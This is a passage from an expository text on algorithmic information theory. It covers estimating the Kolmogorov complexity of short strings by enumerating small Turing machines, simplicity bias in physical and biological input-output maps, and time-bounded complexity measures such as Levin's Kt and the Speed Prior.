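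The drawback of this position is that it doesn't determine which of two individual strings is simpler, because the invariance theorem's constant can always be larger than the difference in their complexities. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) compares a natural machine, on which a string of 0s is simpler than some 0s followed by 1s, with a "gruesome" machine on which the reverse is true. Nothing in the definition of a universal machine favours one over the other. *Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026) makes a similar point about programs that choose the simplest model for a finite set of data. Such a program has to use a particular machine or code, and the invariance theorem does not make that machine or code the correct one.

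*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only for short strings, though it acknowledges that there is no agreed formal definition of a natural machine. The known constants support this for long strings. Suppose two files differ in complexity by a million bits. Two languages must agree on which file is simpler if their interpreters for each other total less than a million bits, and estimates for ordinary languages are well below that. A machine built to reverse the order would need to contain about a million bits of information about the files.

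No known constant is small enough to guarantee that two machines agree about a difference of 50 bits, even if the machines are the lambda calculus and combinatory logic. They may agree anyway, since the constant is only an upper limit on their disagreement, which may be much smaller for most strings. One can test this on short strings by running large numbers of small machines and comparing their outputs.

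## Estimating complexity by running small machines

Compression programs are little use for estimating the complexity of a 12-bit string, because the fixed overhead of the compressed format is longer than the string. In *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, Delahaye and Zenil (2011) instead run every Turing machine of a given small size and count how often each string appears among the outputs. If a string makes up a fraction f of the outputs, they estimate its complexity as −log f, because the coding theorem implies that frequent outputs have short programs. They and their co-authors later named this the Coding Theorem Method.

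### All the two-state machines

The machines are those of the busy beaver problem, with n states, two symbols and a separate halting state. Each machine has 2n rules, one for every combination of state and symbol. A rule can write either symbol, move the head left or right and enter any of the n states, which makes 4n possibilities. Or it can write either symbol and halt, which makes two more. So there are (4n+2)^(2n) machines: 10,000 with two states, about 7.5 million with three, 11 billion with four and 2.7 · 10^13 with five. (The busy beaver proof started from only 16.7 trillion five-state tables because it treats the two halting rules as one.)

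Every machine starts on a blank tape, and its output is the contents of all the cells its head has visited. Delahaye and Zenil count each machine twice, once on a tape filled with 0s and once on a tape filled with 1s, so that neither symbol has an advantage. The two-state machines give 20,000 runs, of which 6,088 halt, all within 6 steps.

We can work out the top of the table by hand. On a tape of 0s, a machine's first step depends only on its rule for state 1 and symbol 0. Two of the ten choices for this rule make the machine halt at once, one leaving "0" and the other "1". A machine that halts at once never uses its other three rules, so these can take any of 10 · 10 · 10 = 1,000 combinations. So 1,000 machines print "0" and 1,000 print "1" in one step. The same happens on a tape of 1s, so 2,000 runs produce each string.

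To halt in the second step, a machine must first write a symbol, move, and enter state 2, because in state 1 it would read another blank cell and repeat the same move forever. Its rule for state 2 and the blank symbol must then halt. This fixes two rules and leaves 100 combinations for the other two. The head can move left or right, so each two-bit string can arise in two ways. That makes 200 machines that print it on each tape, or 400 runs in all. Another 108 runs print each string after more steps.

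| Strings | Runs that print each | Share of halting runs | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2,000 | 0.3285 | 1.61 |
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | 508 | 0.0834 | 3.58 |
| 001, 011, 100, 110 | 6 | 0.0010 | 9.99 |
| 000, 010, 101, 111 | 4 | 0.0007 | 10.57 |
| 0000, 0010, 0100, 0110, 1001, 1011, 1101, 1111 | 2 | 0.0003 | 11.57 |

The other eight four-bit strings, such as 0101, never appear.

These frequencies behave like algorithmic probability because a machine can halt without using all its rules. If it halts after using k of its 2n rules, all (4n+2)^(2n−k) machines that share those k rules print the same string. We would get the same frequencies by choosing each rule at random when the machine first needs it, just as U tosses a coin for each bit that it reads. The rules that the machine uses are then its program. Each rule takes log(4n+2) bits, which is 3.3 bits with two states and 4.5 with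 five, so strings that need few rules are frequent.

### Machines that do not halt

For machines with up to four states, the busy beaver values can be used to identify those that run forever. For example, a four-state machine that has not halted after 107 steps never will. Delahaye and Zenil found that 27 percent of the 22 billion four-state runs halt.

In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues moved on to five-state machines. Nobody had yet proved the five-state busy beaver value, so they stopped any machine still running after 500 steps. To reduce the work, they kept only the machines whose first move goes right and into a new state, which are 4/11 of the total, and found the outputs of the others by reversing strings and exchanging 0s and 1s. They skipped the 42 percent of the remaining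 machines that have no halting rule and so cannot halt. They also abandoned any machine whose head moved into more than five new blank cells in a row, because it must have been in the same state twice while reading blanks and will therefore repeat itself forever. The computation took 18 days on 25 processors.

To check the cutoff, they ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps. Only 50 halted after step 500, and about 1.5 billion were still running at the end. They also fitted an exponential curve to the halting times, which puts the fraction of halting machines that need more than 500 steps at 6 · 10^(-173). The curve must be wrong for slow machines, because it predicts almost none, yet the sample contains 50 and another machine halts after 47,176,870 steps. The sample is better evidence, and if it is typical, about 40,000 of the 9.7 trillion machines they kept halt between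 steps 500 and 5,000. That is too few to affect the common strings, but it could matter for strings that only a few machines print. Now that the five-state busy beaver value has been proved, an exact table is possible in principle.

### How the estimates change with the number of states

The five-state machines print 99,608 different strings, the longest of which has 49 bits. These strings include every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings. The next table compares the estimates, in bits, for six short strings.

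| String | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states | 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| 00 | 3.58 | 3.31 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| 000 | 10.57 | 6.48 | 5.74 | 5.40 |
| 001 | 9.99 | 6.53 | 5.79 | 5.45 |
| 0000 | 11.57 | 10.01 | 8.64 | 7.93 |
| 0001 | never printed | 10.89 | 9.02 | 8.19 |

The values have not settled. The estimate for 0 is still rising, and the one for 0000 is still falling. The order is steadier, though with two states 001 is simpler than 000 and with three or more it is the other way round. (Delahaye and Zenil write that the three-state table preserves the two-state order, but their own figures for these two strings contradict this.)

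On the 1,832 strings that the four-state machines print, the four-state and five-state rankings have a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order, and the estimates differ by at most about 5 bits. Soler-Toscano and colleagues find this agreement informative because there are so many more five-state machines, but the two tables were bound to agree on the common strings. A five-state machine that halts before using all five states behaves exactly like some four-state machine with its states renamed. Three quarters of the halting five-state runs print only one or two bits, and most of these runs are very short.

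### Tests against compressors and other machines

In *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and an Empirical Validation of the Coding Theorem Method* (2012), Zenil, Soler-Toscano and colleagues found a way to compare the estimates with compression despite the overhead. For each length from 10 to 15 bits, they sorted the strings in the five-state table by estimated complexity and divided them into ten equal groups. From each group they made 100 files of 100 randomly chosen strings, for a total of 6,000 files. Each string in a file had its own pair of symbols for 0 and 1. This made it hard for the compressor to use similarities between strings, so the compressed size depended mostly on the patterns within each string.

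Compressed file size increased from the simplest group of strings to the most complex at every length except 15 bits. The table contains fewer than half of the 15-bit strings, and probably lacks the most complex of them. Three compressors gave similar results. The test shows that small Turing machines favour strings with repetitions, since these compressors mainly detect repetition.

The method is meant to detect more than repetition. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of 001010110101, which appears random under entropy-based measures but which many small machines print. The table alone cannot show whether this string has a hidden regularity or is merely easy for this type of machine to print.

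Changing the type of machine is a more direct test. In the 2012 paper on two-dimensional complexity, the team also ran all 1.8 trillion four-state machines whose head can move up and down as well as left and right on a grid. For the 1,832 strings produced by the ordinary four-state machines, the rankings from the two kinds of machine had a correlation of 0.9998. This is partly because shorter strings are more frequent in both tables, but the estimates still had a correlation of 0.994 after a correction for length. But the larger class again contains the smaller one, because some grid machines never move up or down. Soler-Toscano and colleagues cite earlier comparisons with less closely related systems, including cellular automata, in which the rankings were correlated to varying degrees.

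*Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (Zenil, Badillo and colleagues, 2017) repeats the exercise with machines too weak to be universal. The weakest are finite-state transducers, which write their output as they read their input and have no memory except their current state. A string's complexity is then the smallest total length of a transducer's description and an input from which it produces the string. The description has to count because no transducer can simulate all the others. This complexity is computable. The transducer that copies its input has an 8-bit description, so a string's complexity is at most 8 bits more than its length. That leaves finitely many pairs of transducer and input to test, and all of them halt.

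The team also used 40,000 context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for rewriting symbols, and Turing machines whose tape is limited in proportion to the input. The rankings from all these classes were correlated, and they came closer to the ranking from unrestricted Turing machines as the machines became more powerful. According to the paper, algorithmic probability accounts for up to 60 percent of the bias towards simple strings even in the weakest class. This bias therefore doesn't require a universal machine, and two sets of small machines can share it without either being a good substitute for U.

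### Extending the estimates to longer strings

Each additional state multiplies the number of machines by more than a thousand, so tables of this kind will not reach strings of hundreds of bits. For longer strings, Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and their co-authors use the Block Decomposition Method, which cuts the string into blocks short enough to be in the table. If the distinct blocks are b_1, b_2 and so on, and b_i appears n_i times, the estimate for the whole string is the sum over all distinct blocks of

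(estimate for b_i) + log n_i.

A repeated block thus costs its full estimate once and then only the logarithm of the number of copies.

We can apply this to the two coin records from the beginning, with blocks of 4 bits and the four-state table. The alternating record is 16 copies of 0101. The estimate for 0101 is 9.03 bits, so the total is 9.03 + log 16, or about 13 bits. The irregular record contains 12 different blocks, four of which appear twice. The estimates for the 12 blocks add up to about 109 bits and the repetitions add 4, for a total of about 113. The method separates the two records, which the invariance theorem alone could not do.

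However, the formula does not depend on the order of the blocks. Rearranging the 16 blocks of the irregular record leaves the estimate at 113 bits, even if the new order has an obvious pattern. Overlapping blocks reduce this problem but raise the estimates. For an alternating string of 18 bits, Zenil and colleagues move a 12-bit window one bit at a time. The window covers 010101010101 four times and 101010101010 three times, and each has an estimate of 26.99 bits. The total is 26.99 + 26.99 + log 4 + log 3 = 57.6 bits, more than four times the estimate from the non-overlapping 4-bit blocks for a string of 64 bits.

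For long strings, ignoring the order of the blocks makes the estimate far too low. A million coin tosses contain 250,000 blocks of 4 bits, and each of the 16 possible blocks appears about 15,600 times. The formula gives about 368 bits, although the complexity of such a string is almost certainly close to a million bits. Blocks of 12 bits raise the estimate to about 150,000 bits, still much too low. The paper's upper bound on K(x) accounts for the order by adding a term that grows with the number of possible arrangements, and here that term is far larger than the estimate itself. The method is therefore best suited to comparing strings of the same moderate length.

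The formula also adds the full complexity of every distinct block, even when one block is a simple transformation of another. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) revises this with a method that describes some blocks in full and derives each of the others from one of these, adding only the length of the shortest known conversion. In the irregular coin record, for example, flipping every bit turns 1011 into 0100, and the 12 distinct blocks contain five such pairs. The method can also convert the programs that print the blocks. Two programs may differ in a single bit and still print blocks with no visible similarity, and then converting one program into the other takes far fewer bits than converting the blocks directly.

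The paper proposes estimating the information needed to convert x into y by running small machines on a tape that already contains x and counting how many print y. This requires a new enumeration for every x, which takes too much computation for all but the shortest blocks. Choosing the best blocks to describe in full is also NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Apart from a small overhead, the revised estimate is never higher than the original. The revised estimate still leaves out the order of the blocks, so it cannot correct the estimate for a million coin tosses and may even lower it further. The paper includes a roadmap for implementing the method.

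### Vitányi's objections

The coding theorem justifies the estimates, but only up to a constant. Vitányi objects that the papers on the method mention this constant and then ignore it. The constant includes the length of the decoder in the theorem's proof, which Vitányi takes to be far more than 100 bits. He puts the complexities under study below about 20 bits. The five-state estimates actually go up to about 37 bits, but the constant is probably still much larger.

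Tromp's 425-bit universal program for combinatory logic makes Vitányi's figure plausible. But the proof gives only an upper limit on the gap between K(x) and −log m(x), and the gap for a particular string may be much smaller. The objection therefore shows only that the theorem does not support the estimates, which could still be right.

The authors' published defences predate Vitányi's paper. Delahaye and Zenil argued in 2011 that the constant is common to all the values and so should not change their order. This would be true if every estimate were off by the same amount, but the error can differ between strings. If the constant is 100 bits, the theorem can rank two strings only when one is more than 2^100 times as frequent as the other, but the most frequent string in the five-state table is only about 2^35 times as frequent as the rarest.

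Soler-Toscano and colleagues estimate the constant in the invariance theorem as 5 bits, the largest difference between their four-state and five-state tables. They also quote Chaitin, who wrote of their approach that the "dreaded theoretical hole" left by the choice of machine had turned out to be less serious in practice than people had assumed. But the difference does not measure the constant, which has to hold for all strings, because the tables are finite and most of their entries come from the same behaviour.

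Anyone who repeats the enumeration will get the same numbers, and similar kinds of machine produce similar rankings. The method thus measures how readily small Turing machines print a string. Vitányi calls the inference from this measure to K(x) suggestive but impossible to prove correct as it stands.

Vitányi also objects to the weighting of the machines. A formula in *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* appears to give machine number i a weight of 1/i. These weights add up to infinity, so the result is not a semimeasure. Weights that add up to at most 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, would fix this. The frequency tables avoid the problem because the shares in each table add up to exactly 1. But each table covers machines of only one size, and the five-state table gives probability 0 to every string longer than 49 bits, so no such table can dominate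 other weightings as m does.

### An exact enumeration of short programs

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) enumerates programs in a small language, F, instead of Turing machines. F has five instructions. Three of them move the head left, move it right, and flip the bit under it. The other two are brackets, and the code between them repeats as long as the current bit is 1. Without limits on time and memory, F can compute anything a Turing machine can. Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, each for at most 1,024 steps on 128 cells. They gave longer programs less weight, as in the definition of m. The main run used graphics processors, and a separate implementation that did not use them reproduced the counts for short programs exactly.

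F's tape starts out filled with 0s, so 0s take fewer instructions to output than 1s. The output consists of the cells that the head has visited, so the single instruction "move right" outputs 00. To output 10 or 01, the program must also flip one bit, and 11 takes three instructions. As a result, the first bit of the output is 1 with a probability of only 0.278. Ozelim and Zenil correct this by pairing every program with one that outputs the same string with all its bits flipped, which serves the same purpose as Delahaye and Zenil's second run on a tape of 1s. The correction is exact, but it removes only this known bias, and other biases that come from F's design would be harder to recognise.

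The results are stable within F. On Ozelim and Zenil's induction tasks, extending the programs from 6 to 13 instructions changed the predictions by only about 0.002 bits on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. But 13 instructions with five choices each carry only about 30 bits of information, and Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that the invariance constant is not negligible at this scale. None of their robustness checks recomputes the predictions on a second machine. The main purpose of the enumeration was to test language models. The models answered up to 92 percent of the questions correctly, but in nearly all cases their probabilities were further from F's than those of a predictor that chooses each next symbol at random.

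*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) enumerates other universal systems, covering about 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions, and about 34 million runs of Rule 110, a cellular automaton that repeatedly updates each cell in a row from its own value and those of its two neighbours. If unrelated systems like these ranked short strings in the same order, that would be much stronger evidence than the agreement between four-state and five-state Turing machines.

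## Do simple outputs dominate in ordinary systems?

Delahaye and Zenil counted the outputs of many different Turing machines, but a system in nature usually follows one fixed rule, and only its inputs vary. An RNA molecule, for instance, is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, and their order determines which of them bond when the chain folds. The input is the sequence, the output is the pattern of bonds, and the physics of bonding is the fixed map between them. This map is far from universal, since it always finishes and no sequence produces the digits of π, but half of the coding theorem still applies to it.

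### An upper bound for computable maps

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, consider a computable map f with 2^n possible inputs. Let P(x) be the fraction of these inputs that produce x. A program that has f and n can run f on every input, tabulate the fractions, and give each output a codeword of at most −log P(x) + 1 bits by the classical construction for a known distribution. If 1 input in 1,024 produces x, then about 10 bits are enough to specify x, however long it is. Adding the fixed instructions gives

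K(x|f,n) ≤ −log P(x) + a constant,

where K(x|f,n) is the conditional complexity of x given f and n. So P(x) is at most 2^(-K(x|f,n)), up to a constant factor.

This is the harder half of the coding theorem, made easier here because the computation finishes on every input, so the program can complete its table before it assigns any codewords. The inequality is therefore a theorem, with the usual unknown constant, but the steps that follow are approximations.

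K(x) exceeds K(x|f,n) by at most K(f) + K(n), up to a constant. If the map is simple compared with its outputs, we can ignore this difference and use K(x). Since nobody can compute K(x), Dingle and colleagues then replace it with a compression estimate, K'(x). No theorem justifies this replacement. K' is usually higher than K, so the new bound is stricter than the one they proved. A map that often printed the digits of π would violate it, because a compressor does not recognise those digits as simple. Two constants that depend on the map absorb the errors, and the bound becomes

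P(x) ≤ 2^(-aK'(x) − b), approximately.

Dingle and colleagues call this pattern simplicity bias. They expect the bound to fall to about 1/N for the most complex outputs, where N is the number of possible outputs. With b = 0, the slope a is then log N divided by the largest value of K', so it can be estimated without sampling inputs.

The estimate K' comes from an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The algorithm cuts a string into words, each the shortest that has not appeared earlier in the string. K' is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times the logarithm of the string's length. For a string of only 0s or only 1s, K' is just the logarithm. The alternating coin record has three words in each direction, since everything after the first two bits repeats earlier bits, so K' is 3 · 6 = 18 bits. The irregular record has 14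 words forwards and 13 backwards, which gives 81 bits. That is more than the record's 64 bits, so the values are useful only for comparing strings, and the constant a corrects the scale.

### Where the bound worked and where it failed

Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on these four systems, among others.

| System | Input | Output | Share of outputs that half of the inputs produce | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
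| RNA folding | sequence of 55 nucleotides | pattern of bonds | under 0.1% | 0.32 |
| Model of a cell's daily clock | 15 parameters with eight possible values each | rise or fall of a concentration at 50 moments | 2% | 0.31 |
| Financial trading model | random price movements | price above or below its equilibrium at 40 moments | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| Model of plant growth | growth rules of up to 9 symbols | branching shape | 3% | 0.13 |

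An RNA chain of 55 nucleotides has about 10^33 possible sequences and 10^13 structures, too many to examine one by one. The team folded 20,000 random sequences with standard software and used a separate sampling method to estimate how many sequences share each structure. For the clock, they ran a million of the 35 trillion parameter settings.

In all four systems, the highest probability at each complexity level fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, and the slope calculated from the number of outputs matched the data well. For RNA, 10 extra bits of estimated complexity lower the upper bound on probability by a factor of about nine. The team set b from the sampled data, so these plots test the slope of the line but not its height.

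A fifth map showed strong bias but no simplicity bias. It multiplies a 32-bit input by a 32 × 32 matrix with entries chosen randomly from 1 and −1, then outputs 1 for each entry of the product that is not negative and 0 otherwise. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, but an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. Describing this matrix takes about 1,024 bits, while an output has only 32, so an output that is easy to specify given the matrix may be complex without it.

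To test this explanation, the team built matrices in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place, so the first row determines the rest. Among 25,000 of these matrices, simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was simple.

The bound also needs many more inputs than outputs, and enough outputs for the trend to show. The pattern is much less clear for RNA chains of about 10 nucleotides. The map must also be nonlinear, because in a linear map every output that can be produced has the same number of inputs. Even with these conditions, *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* calls it an open question which systems show the bias.

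Neural networks seem to meet the conditions. A network's design maps each setting of its parameters to the function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) notes that this map is simple even when the functions are complicated, because a short procedure can load any parameters and evaluate the network on every input. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), the probabilities of different functions vary by orders of magnitude, and both theory and experiments support an exponential relation between probability and complexity.

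### Why some simple outputs are rare

A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time gives 20 heads in a row with probability 0.12 and 20 tails in a row with probability 10^(-20), though both sequences are as simple as possible. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, cite this kind of process as an easy case of a general pattern, in which many simple outputs have probabilities far below the bound. The pattern appears in nearly every map that researchers have examined.

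On a universal machine, a simple output x cannot have a low probability, because its shortest program alone contributes 2^(-K(x)) to m(x). An ordinary map may have no comparably short way to produce x. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, give the example of a machine with five states and no other memory. It rarely prints fifteen 0s followed by fifteen 1s, because switching at the right point would require counting to fifteen.

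They also folded all of the roughly one billion RNA sequences of 15 nucleotides, which gave 346 structures. Two symmetric structures have the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, but one is 560 times as frequent as the other. The rare one contains several isolated bonds, which are hard to form.

Kraft's inequality limits how often such outputs appear. If an output x is at least d bits below the bound, then P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x|f,n) − d). The values 2^(-K(x|f,n)) add up to at most 1 over all outputs, so the total probability of these outputs is at most 2^(-d), up to a constant factor. A random input therefore produces an output 10 or more bits below the bound at most about once in 1,000 times, even if most possible outputs are that far below it. In the paper's tests on eight maps, the total probability fell with distance from the bound roughly as predicted.

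The rare simple outputs also come from unusual inputs. We can identify an input p by giving its output x and the position of p among the P(x) · 2^n inputs that produce x. Hence, up to a constant,

K(p|f,n) ≤ K(x|f,n) + n + log P(x).

A typical input has complexity close to n, so its output must be close to the bound. An output 10 bits below the bound can come only from inputs that we can compress by about 10 bits or more. For the RNA pair, the most complex sequence that folds into the common structure has an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, on a scale that goes up to 30. The most complex sequence that folds into the rare structure has an estimated complexity of 8.6 bits.

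Alaskandarani and Dingle measured how much the rare simple outputs interfere with prediction. They took 10,000 pairs of outputs from each of four maps and predicted that the simpler output in each pair was more probable. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Map | Pairs from random inputs | Pairs from the list of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with finite memory | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank time series | 81% | 80% |
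| RNA, 35 nucleotides | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The second column is lower because choosing from the list gives rare outputs the same weight as common ones. Only the first map's list was nearly complete, so the other figures in that column are probably too high.

The time series show how an encoding can make a simple pattern rare. Each 16-bit string records whether successive values were above or below the series average. Any steadily growing series gives a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. A string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle requires one sudden collapse and is about 1,000 times rarer, although both strings have the same estimated complexity.

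Alaskandarani and Dingle regard simple outputs that rarely occur as a more serious problem for applications than the choice of reference machine. The invariance constant becomes negligible for complex outputs, but these rare simple outputs do not disappear as outputs grow.

### Shapes that assemble themselves

In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) tested the bias on cubes that stick together face to face. A rule set describes five kinds of cube and gives each face an orientation and one of 31 labels. One label never binds, and the other 30 form 15 matching pairs. Assembly starts with one cube, and others attach at random wherever labels and orientations match, until no free face can bind.

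The team sampled a billion of the more than 10^62 possible rule sets. Only 1.7 percent produced the same finite shape in every test run, and more than half of these stopped at a single cube. The other 7.3 million successful rule sets built about 200,000 different shapes.

The team measured a shape's complexity by the smallest number of kinds of cube needed to build it, the smallest number of labels needed, and the length of the shortest compressed rule set. All three measure the instructions for building the shape rather than a description of the finished shape. On each measure, the highest frequency among shapes of a given complexity fell approximately exponentially as complexity rose. Larger shapes tend to need more instructions and to be rarer, so the team repeated the analysis for shapes of one size, and the trend remained.

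There are about 10^14 shapes of 20 cubes, and only one has all 48 symmetries of a cube. Yet about 1 in 30 of the rule sets that build a 20-cube shape build that one. Symmetry makes a shape more frequent when the same kind of cube can fill several positions. A square of four cubes needs only one kind. A straight rod of four has the same symmetry but needs three kinds, one for the ends and two for the middle, because the two middle cubes meet at a bond whose faces must have different labels. Of the seven shapes with four cubes, the square is the most frequent and the rod the least. For the square, the other four kinds in the rule set can be anything that does not interfere, much like the unused rules of a Turing machine that halts early.

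Even when individual simple outputs are frequent, most random inputs need not produce them, because complex outputs are far more numerous. If there are about 2^k outputs of complexity k and each has a probability of about 2^(-k), then the total probability is about the same at every level of complexity. Agrawal and colleagues report that random neural networks come close to this uniform distribution. For RNA, the total probability peaks at intermediate complexity, because many very simple and very complex strings do not correspond to valid structures.

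### Whether the estimates build in the result

Compressors give repetitive outputs low complexity estimates, and a physical system may produce repetition for unrelated reasons. The plots might then show only that the system tends to produce the kinds of patterns the compressor can shorten. The matrix experiment is the best evidence that the estimate does not create the trend by itself, since the same estimate showed no trend for random matrices. A compressor's failure to detect patterns cannot explain the rare simple outputs either. As Alaskandarani and Dingle point out, such a failure makes an output look too complex, which would put it above the bound rather than below it.

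The self-assembly study also measured complexity more directly, without compression, by counting kinds of cube or labels. Both counts gave the same trend as the compressed rule sets, but they have a bias of their own. The team used the simplest rule set it had sampled for each shape. A rare shape appears in few samples, so its simplest rule set is more likely to be missing, which would make rare shapes look more complex than they are. The team's values for the four-cube shapes matched those from a program that searches for minimal rule sets, and the team left shapes with fewer than three rule sets out of the plots it used to fit the bound. However, the comparison covers only seven small shapes, and the problem should be worst for large, rare ones.

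In *Beyond Typical Strings* (2026), Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues tested whether different estimates of complexity agree on simple strings. Nearly all random strings are complex, so comparing estimates on random strings reveals little about simple ones. They used random walks through successively simpler sets of strings to collect equal numbers from every level of complexity. On 200-bit strings, the 1976 Lempel–Ziv estimate agreed closely with context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the ones before it. Lempel–Ziv agreed less well with the Block Decomposition Method, because that method rated as complex many strings that Lempel–Ziv rated as simple.

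Replacing Lempel–Ziv with context tree weighting would probably not change the simplicity bias plots much, while the Block Decomposition Method might change them more. Agreement between compressors does not show that any of them is close to K, because they can all miss the same regularities. The experiments therefore support a link between an output's frequency and the patterns that these estimates detect. If a system often produced simple strings that look random, the estimates would overstate their complexity.

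## What survives when programs have limited time

The size of a compressed file is computable because a compressor uses only descriptions that can be decoded quickly. We can restrict programs in the same way by setting a time limit t, and define K^t(x) as the length of the shortest program that makes U print x within t steps. The limit may depend on the length of the output, such as n² steps for a string of n bits.

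To compute K^t(x) for an n-bit string x, we run every program of up to about n bits for t steps and keep the shortest one that prints x. The search always finishes because we stop each program after t steps, but there are about 2^n programs to run, or 10^30 for a string of 100 bits. The proof that K is uncomputable does not apply to K^t. A short program can find the first string with K^t(x) > m, but it takes far longer than t steps, so it does not count as a short description of that string.

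A time limit can exclude the most obvious program for a string. A program that computes π by summing 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − ...) needs about ten times as many terms for each further digit, so the first ten billion digits take about 10^(10 billion) terms. Under any realistic limit, the shortest program for these digits has to use a formula that converges faster.

The invariance theorem still holds for time-limited programs if the universal machine is allowed some extra time. A program that takes t steps on another machine can run on a suitable universal machine with only a constant number of extra bits and on the order of t log t steps. The results below ignore terms of order log n, so the difference between plain and prefix-free programs does not matter.

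### Paying for time in bits

Levin's variant, written Kt(x), sets no limit but adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log t : U prints x on input p in t steps }.

Doubling a program's running time therefore adds one bit. The running time of the slow program for π adds about 33 billion bits, as many as it takes to write out the digits. A running time of 10^21 steps adds only about 70.

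This exchange rate comes from universal search, a method Levin discovered for finding a string that we can recognise when we see it, such as the solution to a puzzle. The search proceeds in phases, and phase k runs every program p of at most k bits for 2^(k−|p|) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time. On the toy machine, with the halting times assumed earlier, the allocation is as follows.

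| Phase | Steps for input 00 | Steps for each 3-bit input | Steps for each 4-bit input | Program that first halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 00, after 3 steps |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 100, after 4 steps |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 101, after 6 steps |
| 7 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 010, after 9 steps |
| 9 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 0110, after 20 steps |
| 17 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 8,192 | 0111, after 5,000 steps |

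By Kraft's inequality, phase k takes at most 2^k steps. The inputs 110 and 111 run forever and use a quarter of the steps allowed in every phase, but they never keep other programs from running. A program p that halts after t steps does so in phase |p| + log t, rounded up, so the search finds strings in order of Kt, apart from the rounding.

If a program p solves the puzzle in t steps, universal search has run for at most 4 · 2^|p| · t steps by the time p finishes. If the programs receive the puzzle as an input and the fastest solver is 100 bits long, universal search is slower than that solver by a factor of at most 2^102, plus the time for checking the outputs. This factor does not depend on the size of the puzzle, so no method is faster by more than a constant factor, but a constant this large makes the search useless in practice.

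Lu and Oliveira (2022) illustrate the connection with prime numbers in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*. The fastest method they knew for producing an n-bit prime without random bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so for every n some n-bit prime has a Kt of at most n/2, up to a term of order log n. Conversely, if for every n some n-bit prime had a Kt of at most n/10, universal search would find one in about 2^(n/10) steps.

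The Speed Prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, turns the same allocation into a probability. Let i be the number of coin tosses up to and including the first head. Further tosses supply the input to U, which runs a program p for at most 2^(i−|p|) steps. If p has not halted by then, the output is the empty string. A program p that takes t steps contributes between 1 and 2 times 4^(-|p|)/t to the probability of its output.

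On the toy machine, m gives "0" and "1" the same probability, 5/16. Under the Speed Prior, "0" has probability 1/32 from the program 00, plus about one in a million from 0111, which takes 5,000 steps. The three programs for "1" contribute 1/128, 1/512 and 1/4096, so "0" is about three times as probable as "1".

The Speed Prior is computable. The chance that the phase number i exceeds 20 is 2^(-20), so running the first 20 phases gives every probability to within one in a million. We therefore know how far the estimate can still move, which we never know for the universal distribution m. Each further bit of accuracy doubles the computation.

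### Short and slow, or fast and long

To ask whether frequency and description length still agree, we need frequencies produced by fast programs. A sampler is a program that tosses coins and prints a string of a requested length n in time polynomial in n. If a sampler prints x with probability δ, a time-limited coding theorem would guarantee that K^t(x) is at most log(1/δ) plus a term of order log n, for some polynomial t.

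The original proof does not work under a time limit, because its decoder runs all programs until it knows which strings are frequent. Consider a sampler that tosses 1,000 coins and prints x with probability 2^(-100). To find the frequent outputs, the decoder may have to go through most of the 2^1000 possible sequences of tosses. We could instead store one sequence that leads to x. The decoder then runs the sampler only once, but the description has 1,000 bits instead of about 100.

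In 1986 Levin proved a coding theorem for distributions in which a fast program can add up the probabilities of all strings that come before a given string x in alphabetical order. These sums let the program locate the interval between 0 and 1 that belongs to x, and a short binary fraction inside that interval identifies x. A sampler does not generally provide these sums, because computing them requires counting sequences of coin tosses.

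Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proved the theorem for all samplers in 2009, but only under a strong unproven assumption, which implies that programs can replace coin tosses with bits they compute. Hu, Lu and Oliveira (2026), in *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds*, explain why nobody has removed assumptions of this kind. They consider samplers that print the same n-bit string almost every time. Such a sampler is a tiny description of the string, but it uses coins. A program without coins could try every sequence of tosses and print the most common output, but if the sampler tosses n or more coins, this adds at least n bits to Kt, which is no better than writing out the string.

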